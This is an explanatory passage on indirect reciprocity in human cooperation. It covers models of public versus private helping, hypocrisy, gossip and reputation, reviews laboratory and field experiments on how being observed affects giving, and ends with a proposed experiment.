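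Choice changes the conditions for hypocrisy more than the condition for honesty. Suppose again that everybody shares one opinion. Hypocrites who can choose direct all their public help to people with good reputations, so a good reputation brings more help than it would if donors met random recipients. Each public donation earns a good label, and each public donation goes to someone who has one, so a label brings one donation on average and is worth b. Helping in public pays whenever b exceeds c. Helping in private pays only if qb exceeds c. Hypocrisy is therefore stable if

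1 < b/c < 1/q.

When 30% of games are public and observers see one private game in five, hypocrisy is stable at ratios from about 1.5 to 7.3 with random recipients and from 1 to 5 with partner choice. Partner choice therefore lets hypocrites sustain some cooperation at ratios where random pairing would leave only defection, but it also lets honest donors displace them at a lower ratio.

Choice also makes it easier for honest donors to take over a mixed population. If x is the honest share, the value of a good label is now

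v = b × (p + (1 − p)x)/(p + q(1 − p)x),

which is b times the number of donations made, divided by the number that observers see. With the same shares as above and a benefit three times the cost, honest donors do better than hypocrites once they make up more than 43% of the population, compared with 62% when recipients are random. Honest donors more often have a good reputation, and choice concentrates help on people who do.

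These results assume that observers notice when someone gives to nobody. Roberts's simulations make the same assumption, because each player takes turns as a donor and gets a bad score for giving nothing. Outside a simulation, people who can choose whom to help can usually also help nobody without refusing any particular person. If nobody has a turn to give, a neighbour who stays at home has done nothing that a witness could report. Bob can then avoid helping anyone without blame, using the same freedom that lets Alice avoid him. Hypocrites would keep the good labels they earn in public, and a private gift would bring no return to someone whose reputation was already good.

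Optional games are less forgiving to hypocrites, because a person who accepts a game and then cheats has harmed a particular partner. Suppose, as in the calculation for gradual loss of partners, that a share r of partners learn of each private exploitation and never deal with the cheat again. With n games still to come, cheating once saves c and puts at risk future games worth b − c each. Honesty is the better choice if

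b/c > 1 + 1/(rn).

At a ratio of 3 and with r at one fifth, cheating is advantageous only when fewer than about three games remain. This condition does not depend on the share of public games, because partners who have left do not return, however generous the cheat is in public. If they forgave a cheat who was later generous in public, hypocrisy would become easier again. Partner choice is a greater threat to hypocrites in business deals than in giving to strangers, where it is hard to notice that someone never helps.

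## What the recipient of an unobserved act knows and tells

When a driver passes a stranded motorist on an empty road, the motorist still knows. The model of public and private games leaves out what the recipient knows. Its players never meet twice, and a private act changes the donor's label only with probability q, whatever the recipient thinks of it. In a village, however, the recipient may meet the driver again and may tell other people what happened.

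### Meeting the same person again

Suppose Bob refuses to help someone in private, and let m be the chance that this person later denies him a donation he would otherwise have received. Bob also risks his reputation, at an expected loss of qb/q̄. In an honest population, helping in private is then worthwhile if

b/c > 1/(q/q̄ + m).

With half of all games public and q at 0.2, the threshold is 3 if the two never meet again and about 1.7 if m is one quarter. If nobody else hears of private acts, the threshold becomes 1/m, and cooperation in private depends entirely on direct reciprocity.

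The recipient does best to retaliate at night, when few onlookers would see it. At ratios below 3, refusing Bob at night saves the recipient more than they can expect to lose in reputation.

Schmid, Hilbe and Nowak, with Krishnendu Chatterjee, compared direct and indirect reciprocity in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2021). In their model, random pairs from a population of n people play a prisoner's dilemma. Players always know how others treated them, but they misread a game between two other people with probability ε. Let δ be the chance that two people who have met will meet again. Direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if δ exceeds c/b. Indirect reciprocity can do so if

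δ > c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

In a group of 50 with a benefit three times the cost, direct reciprocity requires δ above one third. If people misread one game in ten, indirect reciprocity requires δ above only 1.4%, because a refusal affects dealings with everyone. Direct reciprocity has the lower threshold once people misread more than a third of other people's games.

Both results rely on forgiveness. Players always respond to help with help, and they forgive a refusal with a probability set so that a player who refuses saves exactly as much as they later lose. This makes players indifferent between helping and refusing, which avoids the scoring dilemma but leaves the strategy only neutrally stable, as Murase and Hilbe proved it must be when opinions are independent.

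The two kinds of reciprocity also differ in how easily they evolve. In simulations with 50 players, a benefit five times the cost and few repeated meetings, populations were close to conditional cooperation 63.5% of the time under indirect reciprocity and 14.7% under direct reciprocity. With endless repetition, the figures were 75.3% and 94.3%. Schmid and colleagues explain that discriminators who rely on reputation do well only once they are common, so they have more trouble displacing defectors.

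Outsiders who miss or misread an act are poorly informed about it, while the recipient knows exactly what happened. Private dealings should therefore depend more on direct reciprocity and work best between people who expect to meet again.

Recipients can also treat others as they themselves were treated, which Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, call generalized reciprocity. It can sustain cooperation if δ exceeds c/b, but in large groups players must be much less forgiving than under direct reciprocity. In simulations where players mainly imitated one another, generalized reciprocity often led to defection.

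### Local partners and strangers

People usually have first-hand experience of a few others and know the rest only by reputation. In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) divide a large population into small neighbourhoods of n people. A share λ of games are local, between members of the same neighbourhood, and the rest are global, between strangers. Everyone has one of four statuses, which combine their last local act (help or refusal) with their public reputation (good or bad). A local game updates both parts, and a global game updates only the reputation.

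Observers use image scoring, under which discriminators do worse than people who help everyone. Kawakatsu and colleagues ask whether local games can remove this weakness. Players using their main strategy play tit-for-tat in local games, helping a partner whose last local act was to help, and help only those strangers who have a good reputation.

This strategy resists defectors if global games are common enough, because a good reputation brings help only from strangers. It resists unconditional helpers if local games are common enough. In a neighbourhood of two, tit-for-tat players receive slightly more help from an unconditional helper than they give back, since they respond to the helper's accidental refusals. For n = 2, some share of local games satisfies both conditions whenever

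b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)],

where μ is again the rate of labelling mistakes and e the rate at which intended help fails. With both at 10%, b/c must exceed about 1.39. At a ratio of 3, the model's equations give a workable range for λ of about 0.42 to 0.54. Larger neighbourhoods make the problem harder, and the strategy can fail if they are too large.

A population can resist invasion even if its members rarely help each other. In this model, intended help can fail but nobody helps by accident, so two tit-for-tat players end up refusing each other permanently after enough mistakes. With half of all games local and the same ratio and error rates, only 7% of possible donations take place.

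The test for invasion is also unusual because people copy only members of their own neighbourhood, so a newcomer fails if their local partner earns more. In the same example, an unconditional helper earns about 1.42 per round (in units of c) and their tit-for-tat partner earns 1.52, but tit-for-tat players elsewhere earn only 0.14. If people could copy successful people in other neighbourhoods, unconditional help would spread. Kawakatsu and colleagues acknowledge that tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself, but defend the local test by arguing that even one friend group taken over by defectors is a real breakdown of cooperation.

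### When experience and reputation conflict

A partner may have refused to help in their own neighbourhood but have a good reputation elsewhere, or the reverse. Kawakatsu and colleagues let players forgive either kind of bad record, but everyone refuses a partner whose two records are both bad. The table, calculated from their equations, gives the long-run share of possible donations that players make when neighbourhoods have two members and half of all games are local.

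| What players forgive in a local partner | Both error rates 1.25% | Both error rates 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bad record | 1% | 7% |
| A bad reputation only (tit-for-tat) | 1% | 7% |
| A local refusal only | 33% | 32% |
| Either one, if the other record is good | 95% | 65% |

Forgiving local refusals matters more because without it, two partners cannot resume helping each other. A person who has refused to help their partner can earn a good reputation by helping a stranger, and the partner then helps them again. Forgiving a bad reputation as well keeps a mistake in a global game from disrupting the local relationship.

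Such forgiveness does little for defectors when errors are rare, since both of their records are usually bad. With an error rate of 1.25% and a ratio of 3, players who forgive either record resist both defectors and unconditional helpers if roughly 54% to 63% of games are local, and about 95% of donations still take place. With an error rate of 20%, defectors in neighbourhoods of two get enough undeserved good labels to exploit this leniency. The leniency works again in neighbourhoods of three, because the two forgiving members keep helping each other. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a local refusal whatever the partner's reputation, protects less well because it also forgives defectors.

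Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013), in *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, tested how people weigh their own experience of someone against that person's reputation. They put 180 students in groups of 12 for at least 100 rounds. In each round, a donor could give up 150 points to give a randomly assigned recipient 250. Donors could first spend 5 points to see how the recipient had recently treated them, and 5 points to see how the recipient had treated others.

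Donors looked up past behaviour before about half of their decisions. When the recipient had mostly helped the donor but mostly refused others, donors helped in 41 of 59 cases (69%). When the recipient had mostly refused the donor but mostly helped others, donors helped in 24 of 53 (45%). A good record of either kind made the other less important, much as it does under the forgiving rule. But these cases come only from donors who paid to see both records, and about half of the participants relied on only one kind of information, according to the supplement to Molleman's paper.

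The students were least forgiving where forgiveness matters most in the model. If people forgave conflicting records at the students' rates and otherwise followed the model's rule, 31% of donations would take place at an error rate of 10%. Swapping the two rates would raise this only to 33%, whereas always forgiving would raise it to 65%. The total amount of forgiveness therefore matters much more here than the students' preference for their own experience.

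These results don't cover local acts that stay secret. Local games in the model are private in the everyday sense, but everybody learns how people treat their local partners, as when news spreads that an admired scientist mistreats trainees. Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that future models could let only some local acts affect public reputation.

The public and private model indicates that secrecy about local acts would make it easier for people to be kind to strangers and unkind to those close to them. Tit-for-tat players who have stopped helping at home help only strangers, as hypocrites do. Without errors, their threshold for resisting defectors is the hypocrisy threshold, q̄/p, with global games as the public ones. If half of all games are local, this threshold is 2 when everyone hears about local acts, but only 1.2 when one in five local acts becomes known.

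### When the recipient talks

Recipients raise q when they tell others about private acts. Suppose half of all games are public and bystanders see one private act in 20, so that the honesty threshold is 10.5. If recipients also tell the community about one private act in four, q rises to about 0.29 and the threshold falls to about 2.2.

This assumes that recipients report help and refusals equally often. Let u be the chance that the community hears of a private refusal, and t the chance that it hears of private help. If mistakes are rare, honesty then requires

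b/c > (p + (1 − p)t)/u.

With half of all games public and both chances at 0.2, the threshold is 3 as before. If recipients only complain, so that t is zero, it falls to 2.5. If they only express thanks, so that u is zero, honesty cannot last at any ratio, because a donor with a good name gains nothing from being thanked and loses nothing by refusing in private. Recipients' complaints therefore help sustain private help, while their thanks raise the threshold by letting a donor who was caught refusing restore a good name sooner.

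False complaints weaken this effect. If recipients complain after 20% of private refusals and 5% of private donations, the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 3.5. It rises to about 5.5 if they complain after 10% of private donations. When complaints are as common after donations as after refusals, donating in private no longer protects a donor's reputation.

Recipients have a reason to complain whether or not they are telling the truth, because once the community thinks badly of Bob, the recipient can refuse to help him on market day without blame. This encourages real victims to speak up, but it also rewards false complaints from people who want an excuse not to return a favour.

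### Lies that nobody has a reason to avoid

Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated lying by people with no stake in what they say. The 100 players aligned their opinions through gossip. Speakers could report honestly, call everybody good, call everybody bad, or report the opposite of every opinion they held. At the start, 80% of players were honest and 80% followed a cooperative strategy.

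Számadó and colleagues ran 1,700 simulations for each of four assessment rules, with benefits from one to five times the cost. Cooperation survived 10,000 steps in 96 runs under Simple Standing, 89 under Shunning, 2 under image scoring and none under Stern Judging. When 90% of players started out honest and cooperative, the highest count rose only to 107.

Speaking did not lower a speaker's payoff, and being believed did not raise it. Honest speakers therefore had no advantage over liars, and their share of the population drifted at random. Once there were enough liars, donors could no longer tell from the labels whom to help, and defectors took over.

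Honest people make the damage worse by repeating lies they believe, so a complaint heard directly from the recipient is much more reliable than the same complaint heard third-hand. Suppose one speaker in five reverses every opinion they pass on. Then 20% of reports are wrong after one retelling and 39% after three. Even if everyone then settled on the same label, the 1/(1 − 2μ) condition would require a benefit 1.7 times the cost after one retelling, 4.6 times after three and almost 13 times after five.

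More gossip does not solve the problem. Számadó and colleagues show that when honest speakers and speakers who report the opposite of their opinion are equally likely to hold each view, gossip spreads the less common view, whether or not it is true. Honest people then stay divided, even where gossip among themselves would have led them to agree.

The simulations do not show that lying always destroys cooperation. Számadó and colleagues argue that honesty can survive if speakers and listeners share an interest, if lying carries a suitable disadvantage, or if listeners can check what they hear. They cite a model by Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata in which people who passed on good reports only when their own experience agreed could hold out against defectors who praised themselves. This required many interactions, so that people had enough experience to compare with the rumours. People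 can check claims this way in a small neighbourhood, but usually not in a large population of strangers.

Villagers who were not there can still wait for a second complaint from a different recipient. If recipients complain after 20% of refusals and 10% of donations, someone who privately refuses two people has a 4% chance of drawing complaints from both, compared with 1% for someone who privately helps two. Two complaints are therefore better evidence of refusal than one, but waiting for the second lets most private refusals go unpunished.

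## Experiments on giving in public and in private

If donors help in order to protect their reputations, as in the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, they should help at least as often in public as in private, and private help should become more common as the chance of discovery, q, rises. Almost any theory in which people care about their reputation makes these two predictions. The model also makes the more unusual prediction that private help should be rarest where discovery is unlikely and most games are public, because a person caught refusing can then restore a good name almost at once. Many studies have examined the effect of observers, but most compare acts that others see with acts that nobody sees.

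### Hiding half of the scores

A donor who helps someone with a good reputation may want to reward that person or to improve their own reputation. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated these motives by hiding the records of half the players at a time. They ran five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. In each of 80 rounds, a computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points so that the recipient got 15. A player's score showed how often they had helped in their last five turns as a donor. Half the players had a visible score for the first 40 rounds and a hidden one for the last 40, and the other half had the reverse. Everyone knew this from the start.

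Donors with a hidden score could still see the visible scores of others. Their choices could not affect their reputation, so if they preferred to help high scorers, it had to be for some reason other than building a reputation. The table shows how often donors helped.

| | Recipient's score visible | Recipient's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score visible | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score hidden | 37% | 32% |

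Donors helped about twice as often when their own score was visible. But donors with hidden scores also helped high scorers more often than low scorers in all five sessions. The recipient's score influenced them more than it influenced donors with visible scores, presumably because they had no score of their own to protect.

Helping most of the time was more profitable than helping every time. A player who kept a visible score of four out of five could expect 2.4 points per round after subtracting the cost of helping, compared with 1.9 for a perfect score and nothing for a score of zero. Four was also the most common visible score, while the most common hidden score was zero. Donors with visible scores helped more often when their score fell below four and less often when it rose above four.

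Of the 80 students, 43 helped at least twice as often when their score was visible as when it was hidden, and 20 of these never helped while it was hidden. Engelmann and Fischbacher call the 43 strongly strategic. They call 39 of the 80 reciprocal because these students clearly favoured recipients with high scores. Strongly strategic students who were not reciprocal earned 1.23 times their session's average, while reciprocal students who were not strongly strategic earned 0.69 times the average. Strongly strategic students earned significantly more than the rest, but the difference between reciprocal and other students was not statistically significant.

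Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that if people copied whoever earned most, strategic players who ignore the recipient's score would soon displace the others and undermine cooperation. This conclusion applies mainly to image scoring, because the scores did not show whom a player had refused to help. They suggest that reciprocal players might survive if observers knew enough to excuse refusals to help low scorers. Some of the strategic players also helped sustain the system they exploited, since 8 of the 20 who never helped when their score was hidden were reciprocal when it was visible.

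Hidden scores correspond to a zero chance of discovery in the public and private model. The two kinds of turn came in separate halves of the session, with all records cleared in between. A donor who cared only about points should therefore never have helped when the score was hidden, but donors helped in about a third of these cases.

### Switching names and giving to charity

Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, had 120 students switch between two pseudonyms. In some rounds, groups of six played a public goods game, in which each player could pay €1.25 into a pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the six, so each player got back only a third of their own contribution. In other rounds, the students played a donation game under one of their pseudonyms, and donors could see everything the recipient had done under that name but not contributions made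 under the other.

The students knew in every round which name they were using. Ten groups first played ten public goods rounds under the name that carried their reputation, contributing in 63% of cases, and then five under the other name, contributing in 44%. Another ten groups played in the reverse order and contributed in 66% of cases with their reputation at stake and 48% without. Semmann had each student connect their control box with a cable chosen from a tangled bunch, to assure them that not even the experimenters could link choices to people.

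Semmann also describes a charity experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2002. In each of 16 rounds, students could give 2.50 German marks to another member of their group, who received 4 marks, and could then make a similar gift to UNICEF. A large screen displayed every choice. Students who gave more to UNICEF received more help than others who were equally generous within the group.

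One member of each group followed secret instructions. Six of these players always gave to UNICEF and six never did, but all helped group members equally often. Donors refused to help the charitable players 30% of the time and the uncharitable ones 52% of the time. The extra help the charitable players received returned only about a third of a mark for each mark they gave to UNICEF. They also received eight votes in a surprise election for a students' council, compared with three for the uncharitable players.

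The evidence about unannounced gifts is weaker. Milinski's *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that control groups gave far less to UNICEF when they knew that nobody would hear of their gifts, but it gives no figures. Semmann's account includes no such groups, and the meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) excluded the experiment because it lacked a control group. In a later experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six students could pay for a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate, and they invested substantially more when others could recognise their pseudonyms than when they were anonymous.

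People also choose to give where others will see them. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite an experiment by Andreoni and Petrie in which participants could contribute to an anonymous project, a publicised one or both, and overwhelmingly chose the publicised one. This fits the expectation that people with limited money will give first where it most improves their reputation.

People may hide acts other than donations. Rockenbach and Milinski found in 2011 that people who wanted observers to accept them as partners hid their severe punishment of others, although the observers chose partners mainly by how cooperatively they had seen them act. Hiding the punishment probably gained the punishers little, since Milinski's review describes punishing defectors as neutral for a person's reputation.

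Concealment matters more when people can hide refusals. In the model, chance determines which private acts become known. Suppose that half of all games are public and that the community hears of one in five private donations and one in five private refusals. Honesty then requires a benefit three times the cost. If people hide half of the refusals that would otherwise come out, the required benefit rises to six times the cost.

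### Sign-up sheets by the mailbox

The largest of these experiments took place outside the laboratory. For *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), Yoeli and colleagues worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents who joined its programme let the company restrict their air conditioning remotely when demand was unusually high. This benefited all users of the grid, at some inconvenience to those who joined.

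The company wrote to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Residents had to enter their name and unit number on some sheets, and a code that did not identify them on others. The letters to 1,408 residents presented the programme as a contribution to the public good, while the letters to another 1,005 did not.

| Residents | Signed up with a code | Signed up with a name |
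|---|---|---|
| All who received the public-good letter | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| All who received the other letter | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Asking for names nearly tripled participation among residents who received the public-good letter. Its effect was almost seven times that of the company's earlier offer of $25. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the company would have needed to offer $174 to get the same effect, assuming the effect of money grew in proportion to the amount.

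The effect of names was significant among owners and in apartment buildings, but not among renters or in separate homes. Renters tend to move sooner, so they have less time to benefit from their neighbours' good opinion. This is consistent with the prediction that short stays weaken the incentive to help, although renters and owners also differ in other ways. When Yoeli and colleagues controlled for several of these, including ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use, the differences in the effect became stronger.

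The comparison of the two letters is less convincing. Yoeli and colleagues expected names to matter less when the letter did not mention the public good, and the gap between named and anonymous sign-ups was smaller after that letter. But it was smaller because more residents signed up anonymously, while residents signed up under their names almost equally often after either letter. The difference between the two gaps was also not significant at the usual 5% level.

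These results show that people care about their reputation, but not that others reward them for having a good one. *Helping in humans and other animals* makes this distinction and notes that real-world evidence of such rewards is scarce. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) provide some in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*. They created profiles on an international website where members do each other services free of charge. The profiles differed only in whether they showed a record of serving others, and members were more likely to grant requests from those that did.

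Observation should have little effect where people do not respond to what they observe. Yoeli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played a public goods game linked to a series of prisoner's dilemmas, so partners could respond to their contributions. Linking the games led to high contributions among participants in the United States, but not among students in Romania, who did not penalise low contributors.

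### The average effect of observation

Bradley and colleagues combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The average correlation between being observable and helping was 0.141. If a study observes half of its participants and half of all participants help, a correlation of this size means that about 57% help when observed and 43% when unobserved. When few people help, even a large relative change produces a small correlation. For example, the near-tripling of sign-ups in California corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12.

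The effect varies widely across studies. Given the spread that Bradley and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.46. Observation can therefore reduce help, as it did in a study of charitable giving in Morocco by Lambarraa and Riener. The table shows the study features that made a significant difference to the effect when Bradley and colleagues examined each one separately.

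| Studies with a stronger effect | Correlation | Studies with a weaker effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices could affect later treatment by others | 0.25 | No such consequences | 0.12 |
| Repeated games | 0.27 | Single games | 0.11 |
| Social dilemmas, usually in groups | 0.25 | Bargaining games, usually in pairs | 0.12 |
| Laboratory | 0.17 | Field or online | 0.08 |

The first two rows are consistent with people helping more when a good reputation is worth more. When Bradley and colleagues considered the significant features together, only repetition remained significant.

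The type of observer also mattered. The largest effect came from people whose only role was to watch, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.15 for fellow participants. Theory predicts that fellow participants should have the most influence, because they can often respond to what they see. The 0.35 estimate comes from only 12 studies. In one of them, by Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, observers stood directly behind the participants as they made their choices. Such close scrutiny may make people uncomfortable about being selfish even if they expect nothing from the observer, or it may make them worry about meeting the observer later.

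*Factors impacting effective altruism*, a 2025 replication study, cites a finding by Alpizar and colleagues that public donations were 25% larger than private ones. The effect was much larger in Zurich, where help doubled and a good score earned future help within the same game.

### Pictures of watching eyes

Unlike real observers, a picture of eyes cannot change how others treat a donor. If such pictures affect giving in the same way as real observers, people are probably responding automatically to a cue rather than working out who might hear of their behaviour. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes two early studies that suggested pictures do have this effect. In one, two stylised eye shapes on a computer desktop made people less selfish. In the other, a photograph of eyes increased payments into a cafeteria's honesty box compared with a picture of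 a flower.

Later work has not supported a general effect of eye images. In 2016, Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. Bradley and colleagues report that these found no overall effect, and cite a study of voter turnout by Matland and Murray as also finding none. An earlier meta-analysis by Nettle and colleagues had found that eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the amount given. Sparks and Barclay concluded in 2013 that any increase in generosity is short-lived, which would make sense if people soon learn to ignore a false cue.

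Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 for studies in which people only felt observed. This result does not show that pictures of eyes increase help, because the category includes other methods, such as sentence-completion tasks that prompt people to think about being in public. It also includes some studies that Northover and colleagues had excluded because they reported only combined results, such as totals per thousand customers. The evidence that real observers increase help is much stronger than the evidence that pictures do.

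### Why people help when nobody can see

Donors in Zurich helped in 32% of cases even when both scores were hidden, and Semmann's students made nearly half of all possible contributions under a name that carried no reputation. This may be because people don't believe they are unobserved. The experimenter, for instance, can usually see their choices. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith found in 1996 that people shared significantly less money with a passive partner when the experimenter could not tell who had made which choice.

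Concern about the experimenter can explain only part of the help. Semmann's students often contributed even though they chose their own cables. If this concern greatly increased unobserved help, adding other observers should have a larger effect in studies that remove it. Bradley and colleagues found correlations of 0.18 in such studies and 0.13 in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

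In Zurich, a player who maintained a visible score of four gave up 2.4 points per round on average and received about 4.8. A self-interested player with a hidden score would therefore have to think it at least 50% likely that the experimenters were secretly displaying it to expect a similar policy to pay off. Few participants can have been so suspicious. But Engelmann and Fischbacher, citing work by Hagen and Hammerstein, note that the experiment may also activate psychological mechanisms adapted to situations where reputation matters.

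Another explanation is that people acquire habits of helping in everyday life, where reputation usually matters, and bring them into the laboratory. Yoeli and colleagues raise the related possibility that people's satisfaction from helping depends on how visible their help is, without any conscious calculation. A habit that ignores the audience could explain the help that remained when reputation was no longer at stake, but not why so many people immediately helped less. In Zurich, help declined only in the last two rounds, and mainly among strongly strategic players with visible scores, although one might expect such a habit to weaken as participants learn that hidden help brings them nothing. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, which may be too short for a lifelong habit to fade.

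People may also care about others. Engelmann and Fischbacher favour a 1998 model by the economist David Levine, in which people care more about those they believe are caring. The model explains why donors with hidden scores preferred to help high scorers. It also explains why donors treated recipients with hidden scores almost like average recipients, since the donors had no information about how caring those recipients were.

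Mistaken beliefs about privacy do not easily explain the preference for high scorers. A donor worried about their own score would gain as much by helping a low scorer as a high scorer, yet donors with hidden scores distinguished between the two more sharply than donors with visible scores. Conditional concern for others and an internalised rule of helping those who help others both fit this result well. An experiment could separate these two explanations by varying the benefit to the recipient while keeping donors' scores hidden. A larger benefit should increase helping more among people who care about the recipient than among people who follow a fixed rule.

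### An experiment that varies both p and q

None of these experiments varied both the share of public games, p, and the chance that observers discover a private act, q. In the Zurich experiment and in Semmann's, q was zero for hidden acts. When q is zero, the model predicts no private help regardless of the share of public games, so neither experiment can show whether more public games reduce private help. In 2015, Ohtsuki and colleagues called for laboratory or field studies that mix public and private games.

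A suitable experiment could use the payoffs from the Zurich experiment, where the benefit was 2.5 times the cost. Before each choice, donors would learn whether the game was public or private. The computer would reveal every public act and a random fraction q of private ones. An unrevealed act would leave the donor's label unchanged. The table applies the thresholds for honesty and hypocrisy to four combinations of p and q.

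| Public games (p) | Private acts revealed (q) | Honesty stable if b/c is | Hypocrisy stable if b/c is | Cooperative prediction at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | above 1.4 | 2.8 to 14 | Honesty |
| 10% | 50% | above 1.1 | 5.5 to 11 | Honesty |
| 90% | 20% | above 4.6 | 1.02 to 5.1 | Hypocrisy |
| 90% | 50% | above 1.9 | 1.06 to 2.1 | Honesty |

At these values, only one of the two strategies is stable in each condition, so private help should collapse only where public games are common and discovery is rare. Unconditional defection is stable in every condition, so all groups should start with good labels and some practice in cooperating.

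The computer should assign the labels by Simple Standing, because participants left to judge for themselves might use image scoring, under which honesty is not stable. In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tested whether people use image scoring by secretly instructing one member of each group never to give. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, other players penalised those who refused to give to this person, and did so almost as often as image scoring predicts. *Helping in humans and other animals* cites more recent evidence suggesting that people sometimes consider the context of an act.

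Each session should end at random, and players should always be able to expect at least 20 more turns as donors, because the predictions fail when little time remains. Participants should choose without the experimenter knowing who they are. Two further conditions with q at zero, one for each share of public games, would measure how much people help in private for reasons unrelated to discovery. Since members of a group influence one another, the group is the unit of analysis. Ten groups of 16 for each of the six conditions would require 960 participants.

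The result would also help show how observers' judgements affect private help. If people respond only to the chance of discovery, the share of public games should make no difference. If observers compare a person's public and private behaviour and penalise inconsistency, more public games could increase private help. A second version of the experiment could test this by giving each player separate public and private labels and counting a player as good only if both labels are good. Honesty would then be stable in all four combinations, and private help should persist even with 90% of games public and only one private act in five revealed.
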